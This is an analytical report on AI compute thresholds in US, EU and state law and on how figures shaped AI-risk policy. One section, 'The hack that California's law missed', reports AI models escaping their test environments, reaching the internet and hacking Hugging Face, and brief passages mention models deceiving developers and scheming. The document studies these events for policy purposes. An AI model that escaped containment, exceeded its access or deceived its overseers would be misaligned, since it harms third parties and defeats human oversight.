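A run at the European threshold costs a tenth as much, or about $19 million at the lower price. A well-funded university laboratory could pass the biological threshold, since 128 chips would do so in about a month for $185,000.

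The order's threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. At 30 per cent utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 39 days.

Journalists sometimes confused the total number of operations used to train a model with the number performed per second. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), an Associated Press story, gave the reporting threshold for models as 10^26 operations per second, a speed that would take 100 billion H100s.

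### Who chose the numbers

Some online summaries credit Epoch AI with both thresholds, but no official who drafted either rule seems to have said so, and Epoch claimed much less. Epoch's report on its help to British officials also lists the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, but names no European document that used its work. Epoch was looking for new funders at the time and had every reason to mention a contribution to a number in a presidential order or a European law. Its modest claim therefore makes direct authorship unlikely but doesn't rule it out, since the consultations may have covered the threshold.

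The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP had already appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and a large group of colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper gave the number as an example of a simple threshold for models that might have dangerous abilities. Sara Hooker, one of the co-authors, became the best-known critic of such thresholds a year later.

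The White House had also settled on a principle that leads to about the same threshold. The voluntary safety commitments it announced from seven AI companies in July 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4. A threshold of 10^26 operations, about five times GPT-4's estimated compute, puts that principle in numerical terms.

People often say that an official described the American threshold as just above existing models. The Associated Press story has a similar claim, but it only paraphrases unnamed people who had "crafted such regulations." They called the thresholds an imperfect starting point for separating the best current systems from the next generation. The story covers both the order and a Californian bill, so it isn't clear that any of these people worked in the White House. The voluntary commitments are stronger evidence, because the White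 House published them.

Biden's advisers would have been interested in compute without Epoch. Ben Buchanan led much of the administration's AI policy from the chief of staff's office, according to the think tank CSIS (2024), which interviewed him. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* describes a small White House team that had learned about scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with more compute) and moved early to restrict exports of advanced chips. Those restrictions began in October 2022, a year before the order. Officials could also ask OpenAI directly how much compute GPT-4 had used, which Epoch could only estimate.

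The European Commission said in a Q&A published in December 2023 that its threshold captured the most advanced models of the day, "namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and likely Google DeepMind's Gemini". Politics probably influenced the choice too. A few weeks earlier, France, Germany and Italy had opposed binding rules for such models, partly to protect companies such as the French developer Mistral, whose models were then below the threshold of 10^25 operations. But Epoch estimated that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, had used about twice that amount.

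So the evidence that officials derived either threshold from Epoch's data is weak. Both thresholds are powers of ten, the sort of number people choose by judgement. A calculation from a database would more likely have given something like 4 × 10^25.

The data were much more useful for checking whom a threshold would cover. The Commission's answer is one such check, and "likely" suggests that officials were using an outside estimate for Gemini, whether Epoch's or someone else's. Epoch did the same for the American biological threshold, but only after Biden had signed the order. It found that one protein model, the Chinese xTrimoPGLM, exceeded 10^23 operations. It also found that the order did not make clear how to treat a general model later trained further on biological data, or a model trained on a mixture. A check before the signing could have exposed that gap. Meta's ESM-2, the best-known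 American protein model, had used about 7 × 10^22 operations, so the biological threshold was also just above the leading American system. By June 2024 EvolutionaryScale, an American start-up, had released a protein model that used ten times the threshold.

Compute data also helped supporters defend the thresholds once they existed. In the 2024 story, Anthony Aguirre, of Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, called the compute number "by general consensus" the best measure available. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the Californian bill, argued that a threshold of 10^26 excluded the models already on the market, which developers had tested for highly hazardous abilities. He could argue this only because people knew roughly how much compute those models had used.

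### Why use compute at all

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, gave the most careful defence of these thresholds, based mainly on timing and cost. A developer can calculate a model's compute before training it, but can test for dangerous abilities only once the model exists. Compute is also easy to measure, outsiders can partly verify it, and it is hard to reduce without making the model worse. Large amounts of compute are expensive, so a threshold leaves small firms and most academics alone. Heim and Koessler proposed that regulators use compute as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely, then use tests of those models to decide what to do next. They did not claim that compute measures danger.

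Girish Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued more broadly in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is easier to detect than data or algorithms because it requires large buildings full of chips. Governments can monitor its supply, since a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips. They can also count it and deny people access to it, which is harder with an algorithm that someone can send by email.

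Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), applied the argument to law. A legal trigger has to be clear enough for a company to know in advance whether the law covers it. Compute meets that standard better than a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities". They accepted that a threshold would catch some harmless models, but thought this tolerable if the threshold at first triggers only a duty to notify the government or test the model. A compute threshold would be a much worse basis for a ban.

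Opponents rejected even this modest role. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model of that size. The American order would presumably not have prevented this, since it only required a report. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, made the better objection that some smaller models have a much larger effect on society because more people use them, which a compute threshold ignores. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission consider the number of users.

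Hooker, who then led the non-profit research arm of the AI company Cohere, wrote in July 2024 that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She saw no clear scientific support for using compute as a proxy for risk. The relationship between compute and ability changes as developers find better data, better training methods and ways to improve a finished model, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. If governments used compute anyway, she wanted them to adjust the threshold each year to the models being released and to use other measures of risk as well.

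Estimates of algorithmic progress for language models, which run from about threefold to sixfold a year, illustrate her point. After three years at threefold, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model from October 2023 with 10^26 ÷ 27, or 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At sixfold, it would need 10^26 ÷ 216, or 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Both figures are below the European and American thresholds.

One response is to lower the threshold every year, but the two rates imply very different adjustments. Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown suggested a better response in 2023. Better algorithms also help the companies with the most compute, so the largest models should reach any new dangerous ability first. By the time smaller developers catch up, governments and other companies will have had some warning and can prepare defences. On this view, a threshold should rise with the frontier, and it does not matter if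 models below it gain old abilities. The argument holds only if the most capable models are also among those trained with the most compute.

Compute thresholds have more trouble accounting for improvements made after the main training run. In 2023 Epoch and its collaborators found that several techniques applied to a finished language model, such as teaching it to use tools, could improve it as much as training it with 10 to 100 times more compute. Most of these techniques used less than a tenth of the original training compute, and often less than a hundredth. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26 or more, while its official total rose to at most 2.2 × 10^25. The European and Californian laws count later training toward the total, but this captures almost none of the improvement.

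Users can also improve the results by letting a model work for longer on each answer. Epoch found that using 10 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer could again be worth 10 to 100 times more training compute. Developers can't include this in a training total because it depends on how people later use the model. Heim and Koessler's best defence of compute thresholds here is that they only have to identify the models worth testing. Regulators can let those models use tools and think for longer during testing, but the threshold still has to select the right models.

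### What happened to the thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Reports to the Commerce Department | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (agreed December 2023) | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 and $100 million | Safety plans and testing | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
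| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published reports and incident reporting | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Similar to SB 53 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule with the same 10^26 threshold in September 2024 but never finalized it. In its last week, the Biden administration also used that threshold to restrict exports of the most advanced closed models. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and his administration abandoned the export rule that May. The reporting duty ended about a month before xAI released Grok 3, the first publicly released model that outsiders widely estimated to be above the threshold.

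The federal government has since chosen a trigger based on what a model can do, which is close to what Sam Altman told senators he preferred in May 2023. An executive order of June 2026 gave several agencies 60 days to develop what Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes as a classified process for testing AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The results decide which are "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency has the final say, according to Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026). This approach avoids most of Hooker's objections, but a company cannot calculate in advance whether a secret test will cover its model, and nobody outside government can check whether the agency applies the test evenly.

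California's first bill to use a compute threshold, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. At 2024 prices the cost condition added little, because training runs that large on rented chips usually cost more than $100 million anyway. But the compute that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so within about two years a run of 10^26 operations could have cost less than $100 million and fallen outside the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting, roughly as Hooker does, that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

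Newsom then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which drew on empirical research, historical comparisons and simulations. It accepted compute thresholds as a starting point and advised lawmakers to keep the ability to update both the numbers and the measures behind them. But according to a California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53, legislators trying to satisfy the bill's opponents removed the Attorney General's power to adjust its definitions, excluded every model below the compute threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits. They also raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. State officials can recommend a new threshold each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt it.

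SB 53 counts the operations used in later training, including reinforcement learning, as well as those in the original run, toward its compute threshold. Developers must publish a report when they release a model above the threshold. Large developers must also assess the catastrophic risks of using such models inside the company, and the California Legislature exempted those assessments from public-records requests.

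New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as another state with a law on the most powerful models, and defends transparency rules as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a law that requires only transparency still has to cover the right models, and California's threshold is as fixed as any detailed rule.

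In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on applying its threshold. Compute used for pre-training, later training and generating synthetic data all counts towards it. The guidelines describe the same two estimation methods that Epoch uses, but developers may choose their own if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. Outside estimates are much rougher than that, so the developer has to make the calculation. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25.

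The guidelines also make a company that modifies someone else's model legally responsible for it as a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Epoch's 2023 finding suggests that this limit is far too lenient. If techniques that use under a tenth of the original compute can have the same effect as a tenfold increase in training compute, a company could transform a model and stay well below the limit.

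### The hack that California's law missed

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), none of these events triggered a duty under SB 53, and OpenAI disclosed its incident voluntarily. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack had not met the law's "reporting threshold".

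Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said the incident fell outside the rules because they rely on the 10^26 compute threshold alone. That may be part of the explanation, but SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly. Apart from some cases of a model deceiving its developer, the term mostly covers death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law describes a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in that exposes data would probably not have qualified, whatever the model's compute.

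OpenAI instead asked for the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to treat as serious any conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This was a considerable shift, since OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed. Its proposal would have addressed the incident more directly than a lower compute threshold would. But if OpenAI's two models were below 10^26, the amendment would not have covered them unless California also lowered the threshold.

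In November, California's advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), recommended mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing at every stage from training to release. The announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), also proposes letting the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will affect rules elsewhere. New York has already copied California's threshold.

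### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year used less than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. Outsiders had assumed that the models of 2026 were well above that level, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. In 2020 he led the work on scaling laws that popularised the formula of six operations per parameter per token and helped make compute the standard measure of AI progress.

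McCandlish repeated the point publicly the same day. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports his explanation that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs do not grow much.

Anthropic did not give a total for any model, and "most" allows exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. This rules out the easiest explanation, that Anthropic was counting only the first stage. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic's statement is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. If so, the most capable models may still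 be the ones with the most compute, and the defence offered by Pilz and colleagues partly holds. But if some of the models below the threshold advanced the frontier, those models were not minor.

Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because he believes it trains models more efficiently and so has more of them between the two figures. He also acknowledged that revealing even this much about compute would help competitors. Although Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient, its proposal goes against its commercial interest.

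Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring California into line with Europe, but algorithmic progress would offset the tenfold cut in about two years if algorithms improve threefold a year, or in about 15 months if they improve sixfold. Legislators needed two years to get from SB 1047's introduction to a working law, so they would have to start on the next change almost immediately.

Kaplan discussed another measure that labs could use, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November that labs set common limits on it and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects what a model has learned rather than how much compute its training used, so it captures improvements in algorithms. But it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds,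 a serious flaw when so much recent progress has come from that stage. A company can forecast the loss before training but can't know it exactly.

The disclosure suggests that outside estimates have a bias as well as a wide margin of error. When Epoch infers a model's compute from its test scores, it in effect assumes that developers are about equally efficient. If Anthropic gets the same score from a fifth of the compute, this method will overestimate compute fivefold for every Claude model it is applied to. Adding more Claude models to the database would not reduce the error.

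Such a bias would also make algorithmic progress look slower than it is. Suppose a 2024 model used 10^26 FLOP and a 2026 model of equal ability used 10^25, but outsiders estimated that the newer one used 5 × 10^25. They would measure a twofold gain over two years, or 1.4-fold a year, when the true gain was tenfold, or 3.2-fold a year. The Claude figures are too vague to show the size of the real effect, which may be small for companies that disclose more.

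Several proposals for an international agreement on AI rely on monitoring large computing clusters, on the assumption that nobody could build a dangerous model without one. On LessWrong, backslashN worried that smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough, or might be already. Anthropic's figures do not show this. A run of 5 × 10^25 operations still takes nearly two million H100-days, or more than six months on 10,000 chips, and the developer also needs the research that made such a run sufficient. Inspectors could find a cluster of that size, but they would have many more to inspect than if they monitored only clusters capable of a run of 10^26 operations.

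Regulators can ask developers for compute figures instead of estimating them. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record the compute they used and report it to the Commission's AI Office on request. These records are not public, so researchers who track the field, and the journalists and legislators who rely on them, still depend on what companies choose to disclose.

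## Whether the numbers made the claims more credible

When officials turned to AI in 2023, Epoch's growth rates, AI Impacts' survey and Metaculus's dates were ready for them. The argument that this made claims about AI risk more believable has four premises:

1. Officials cited the numbers.
2. They trusted claims with numbers more than claims without them.
3. They would have had nothing equivalent otherwise.
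4. Their trust in measurements of AI progress carried over to claims about catastrophe.

The argument works only if all four are true, so someone who is 80 per cent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41 per cent sure of the conclusion (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

British officials cited the numbers, and Epoch's growth rates appear throughout the summit papers. Senators hardly mentioned them, and there is little sign that the drafters of the American and European compute thresholds used Epoch's data. So the argument applies mainly to British civil servants. Even there, a citation doesn't show whether the number persuaded the person who cited it. Experiments can test persuasion more directly, although nearly all of them use members of the public.

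### Experiments on numbers and persuasion

Numbers seem to make a text more credible. In a study that Hollander (2011) recounts in a blog post, Willem Koetsenruijter compared news stories that contained numbers with versions that used broader terms, and readers found the versions with numbers more credible. Pedersen, in *Politicians appear more competent*, argues that voters also see politicians who use numbers as more able. That gives legislators a reason to quote a figure even if it didn't change their minds.

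Finding a text credible is different from being persuaded by it. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 61 papers on statistics and anecdotes. It found that anecdotes were more persuasive when the subject engaged people emotionally, for example because it involved a severe threat or affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild or affected someone else.

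Few people have strong feelings about training compute, so this finding suggests that figures should help the claim that AI is advancing fast. Extinction is the most severe kind of threat, so a story should work better there, unless the listener finds the idea too remote to feel anything about. A second meta-analysis, *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), similarly found that stories raised people's sense of environmental risk, while the effect of statistics depended more on circumstances.

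Anecdotes are also easier to remember than statistics, as Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023) found in *Stories, statistics, and memory*. This may be why AI Impacts' extinction figure got most of its publicity only after Tristan Harris compared it to the risk of a plane crash, seven months after Katja Grace published it.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In one, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others saw the figure with either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence warning that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 for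 the single figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

Researchers often express such gaps as an effect size:

d = difference between two averages ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary. Here it was about 1.35, so the warning sentence had an effect of 1.01 ÷ 1.35, or 0.75. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled all four online experiments, the effects were smaller:

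| How the text expressed doubt | Effect on trust in the number | Effect on trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| As a range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| In words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.55 means that the average person who saw no warning trusted the number more than did about 71 per cent of those who saw a warning in words. When the uncertainty was given as a range, the share was only 56 per cent. On the BBC site, readers of an article that put unemployment at 3.9 per cent noticed the uncertainty when the article included the range 3.7 to 4.1, but they trusted the figure about as much as readers who saw no range.

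AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* passes this result on to its readers, advising that expressing uncertainty in numbers "is fine" because people lose some confidence in the number but not in its source. That is good advice for figures about the past, such as training compute, but it may not hold for forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range rather than a single number. Reactions to ranges also vary. Across several studies covered by the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25 and 49 per cent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of the opposite.

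British officials used phrases such as "a real possibility" to describe the danger of losing control of AI. In the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, expressing uncertainty in words reduced trust the most. But those experiments always put the words beside a number, so they did not test a warning without one.

### Experiments on warnings about AI

AI Impacts itself ran the most relevant test, a series of four polls of about 570 Americans in 2024, 500 of them in the largest poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or something close to it, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated again. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in the largest poll, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 per cent.

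The argument from expert opinion did worst of all. This counts against the view that the survey of researchers made the danger more believable, because that argument depends on surveys and forecasts. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives 0.4 to 5 per cent as an example of the chance typical experts assign, but the median participant had started at 11 per cent. Someone who thinks the risk is 11 per cent has a good reason to worry less after learning that experts say 5 or less. Harris had presented much the same data as half of all researchers giving 10 per cent or more, which sounds far more alarming.

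The polls were rough, as the people who ran them admit. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates, so much of the polling was probably noise. In an earlier, smaller round that printed counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. That round may be closer to the situation of officials, who nearly always hear the other side as well.

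For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly assigned 111 AI experts to read one of four short texts: a warning by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary technology article for comparison. None of the texts significantly changed the experts' agreement with nine statements about AI risk, but with only about 28 people per text, Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

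Newcomers seem easier to persuade than experts, at least in the short term. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 people's answers before and after a talk at Harvard about a book on the dangers of superintelligence. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20 per cent lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, so the result can't be generalised far. But most officials in early 2023 were newcomers too, and the study suggests that their estimates could have changed a lot after they heard an argument.

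Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them much more. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this result against the theory that one worry crowds out the other. But concern does not necessarily lead to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found existential risk the least effective theme in every demographic group, with jobs and children the most effective.

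None of these studies seems to have compared the same warning about AI with and without a figure, and none had officials as participants. Officials may judge figures differently from poll respondents, because they have to defend in public whatever they rely on and may have staff who can check it. They are also short of time and often know little more about AI than anyone else.

### What staff and legislators responded to

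Nobody seems to have interviewed officials systematically about whether these figures changed their minds. The best first-hand evidence comes from people who lobbied them.

Akash Wasil, who worked with the Center for AI Safety, had between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, written under the name Orpheus, Wasil recalled expecting them to dismiss extinction as science fiction. Most staffers had no firm view and wanted someone to explain the basics, such as what a large language model is. After the extinction statement was published, Wasil mentioned it in meetings. Many staffers asked whether Wasil had a draft bill.

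Wasil's account includes details as small as regret at not bringing business cards from the start, but no survey result, compute trend or forecast. Wasil was writing from memory six months later, so the omission is weak evidence that such figures never came up. It is better evidence that Wasil did not count them among the things that had worked. Wasil had also helped draft the extinction statement and so had a reason to rate it highly.

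Interest rarely led to action. About one office in ten was considering legislation, and Wasil counted only about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help. A commenter on Orpheus's post thought even this was too optimistic, arguing that congressional offices hire people partly for their skill at pretending to listen.

Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a British group campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, briefed more than 70 members of the Westminster and devolved parliaments between late 2024 and May 2025. Her account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), compares two ways of opening a meeting. When she began by claiming that AI could cause extinction, lawmakers asked how, and she had to prove it without any authority of her own. When she began with the extinction statement and handed over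 the list of signatories, they read the names, sometimes remarking on Bill Gates, and took the subject seriously from then on.

The numbers García Martínez used were about voters. She quoted a YouGov poll in which 87 per cent of people wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. She also brought press cuttings, which parliamentarians often asked to keep. To illustrate loss of control, she recommends using a study that shows AI models are capable of scheming, but only after explaining how such systems work.

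In the first half of García Martínez's briefings, about 25 people, or one in three of those she met, signed ControlAI's statement. According to *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by February 2026 she had given 140 briefings and more than 100 people had signed, so the second half brought in about three times as many supporters as the first. She says recruiting became easier after 40 or 50 people had signed, because members saw colleagues they trusted on the list. She also credits the rapid progress of AI and the spread of deepfakes. Her evidence comes from people who agreed to meet a campaigner, and a backbencher risks little by signing a statement. Some signatories have done more. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, John McDonnell and Sir Desmond Swayne were among 11 MPs who sponsored an amendment that would make the government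 report on the possible causes of AI emergencies, including superintelligence.

Other campaigners choose similar numbers. *Cheat sheet*, a 2026 guide for citizens who lobby legislators, lists six "key stats to drop". Four of them count people or governments that share the concern, including 695 signatories of the extinction statement and the 97 per cent of Americans who want rules for AI. The only probability is a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, estimated by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The six include neither AI Impacts' survey nor any compute trend.

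### Why civil servants want figures

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter argued that institutions that outsiders distrust turn to figures. Officials can simply use their judgement if people accept it, but those who face hostile committees, courts or rival agencies need a procedure that seems to leave no room for personal preference. Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". On this account, officials can rely on numbers without being persuaded by them.

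His main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and harbours. When railways, power companies and other agencies attacked its projects, its engineers responded by calculating costs and benefits under increasingly uniform rules. French state engineers were an elite with secure positions. They also made calculations but kept much more freedom to use their own judgement. British actuaries in the 1850s resisted Parliament's wish for a standard formula to show whether an insurance company was sound, insisting that only an experienced professional could tell.

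In 2023, policymakers seem to have relied more on numbers when others could dispute their claims. Senators are elected and expected to take sides, so they could argue from a song that ChatGPT had written. British civil servants used Epoch's growth rates because they were writing for foreign delegates, company lawyers and journalists who might challenge any claim. In Europe, where a company may contest its obligations, legislators wrote a specific number of computing operations into law because a company can calculate it and a regulator can check the calculation.

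Porter's account can also explain why the same British officials avoided the extinction survey. A figure protects an official only if it stands up to criticism. Anyone with the data can recalculate the growth of training compute, while critics had already discovered that "half of AI researchers" meant 81 people. On this view, a figure in a government paper is much better evidence of what its writers expected critics to accept than of what had convinced the writers themselves.

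### How a number can cost credibility

A number can also make a claim easier to attack. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, Anne Marthe van der Bles warned that the media report very uncertain estimates as absolutes, which may cause resentment if people feel misled. The British claim that training compute had grown 55-million-fold in a decade, far faster than the growth rates cited beside it, risked causing such resentment.

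After Melanie Mitchell pointed out how few answers the extinction figure was based on, much of the discussion was about the survey instead of the danger. A larger repeat of the survey that autumn produced a similar figure, but by then the Government Office for Science had cited Mitchell's criticism in its summit paper. The extinction statement has no sample size or response rate to examine, so its critics had to question the signatories' motives instead.

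Individual estimates have a different weakness, because there are so many to choose from. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates of the chance of doom that run from under 0.01 per cent, from Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, from Roman Yampolskiy. If a campaigner quotes Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent and an opponent quotes LeCun, a legislator may reasonably conclude that nobody knows.

Funding is the other weak point. The article *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes an unnamed biosecurity researcher who describes Open Philanthropy's spending in Washington as "an epic infiltration". The complaint was about think tanks and programmes that placed staff in congressional offices. But Open Philanthropy also funded Epoch, AI Impacts, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, so anyone who distrusted the think tanks had the same reason to distrust the figures. The funding doesn't make any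 of the figures wrong, and other researchers can recalculate most of them, but the people most suspicious of the cause would have found them least persuasive.

### What officials would have had anyway

Suppose that none of the four organisations had existed. For training compute, the obvious substitute was OpenAI's analysis of 2018, which gave a doubling time of 3.4 months. An official who extended that trend over the next five years would have got:

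2^(60 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 205,000-fold growth

Epoch later measured fourfold yearly growth for the largest models, which puts the true figure at about 1,000-fold. Without Epoch, the readily available number would have been roughly 200 times too high. It would have made AI's progress look more alarming, but sceptics could have discredited it by pointing out that its data stopped in 2017. Epoch's main contribution was therefore a more accurate number, which made the claim easier to defend.

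Jaime Sevilla and colleagues published their study of training compute before they founded Epoch, so a version current to early 2022 would probably have existed without Epoch. Outsiders could also have estimated the compute of any model whose size and training data were public, though not GPT-4's.

The surveys that could have been quoted instead were less dramatic on extinction. The median in Baobao Zhang and colleagues' survey was only 2 per cent, and Harris's plane comparison would hardly have frightened an audience if half the engineers had given the plane at least a 2 per cent chance of crashing. Julian Michael and colleagues' survey of language researchers had no probabilities to quote. Still, either survey would have shown that more than a few eccentrics were worried.

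Academics also advised congressional staff in person. Akin's *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023) reports that 28 staffers attended a three-day AI workshop at Stanford that summer. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Congress's own audit office set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has since grown from 49 people to more than 100, although one specialist there calls it only "better than nothing".

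Officials could not have quickly found a substitute for the up-to-date data. Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June 2023 and the papers appeared in October. After sending out its 2023 survey, AI Impacts took about three months to publish the results, and Epoch had spent over a year building its database. British officials could use unpublished estimates of algorithmic progress because researchers had already been working on them. The claim that nothing equivalent was available is therefore roughly true of recent growth rates. On other questions, officials would have had older, less complete figures that supported much the same conclusions.

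### Names without figures

The last premise is that people who trusted the measurements became readier to believe in catastrophe. Some carry-over is reasonable. If a catastrophe requires general AI, then:

chance of catastrophe = chance of general AI × chance of catastrophe if it arrives

Suppose someone thinks general AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving this century, and a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is then 5 per cent. If data on compute persuade that person that general AI is 90 per cent likely, the risk rises to 9 per cent. Such data could not raise it above 10 per cent, because measurements of progress have little bearing on whether people could control the result.

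The clearest case in 2023 of numbers lending credibility to claims about AI's dangers is Richard Blumenthal's opening speech at the July hearing, which moved from faster chips and better algorithms to nearer dangers. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) reports that he praised the witnesses for "objective, fact-based views" of dangers that included human extinction. But the views he called fact-based were the judgements of Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Russell.

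That suggests a simpler explanation, which is that people believed the warnings because of who gave them. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and the extinction statement followed at the end of the month. Neither involved a figure. The best-known claims of that year differed both in whether they had a number and in who stood behind them:

| Claim | Figure | Who stood behind it | Who took it up in 2023 |
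|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement | None | Named scientists and company heads | British officials; campaigners in Congress |
| Hinton's warnings | None | A famous scientist | British officials; Malo Bourgon's Senate statement |
| Amodei's testimony on biological weapons | 2 to 3 years | The head of an AI company | Blumenthal |
| AI Impacts' survey | Half gave 10% or more | Unnamed conference authors | Television and newspapers; British footnotes |
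| Metaculus | General AI by 2031 | Users of a website | Technology sites; a British annex |
| Forecasting tournament | 0.38% | Unnamed superforecasters | The Economist |

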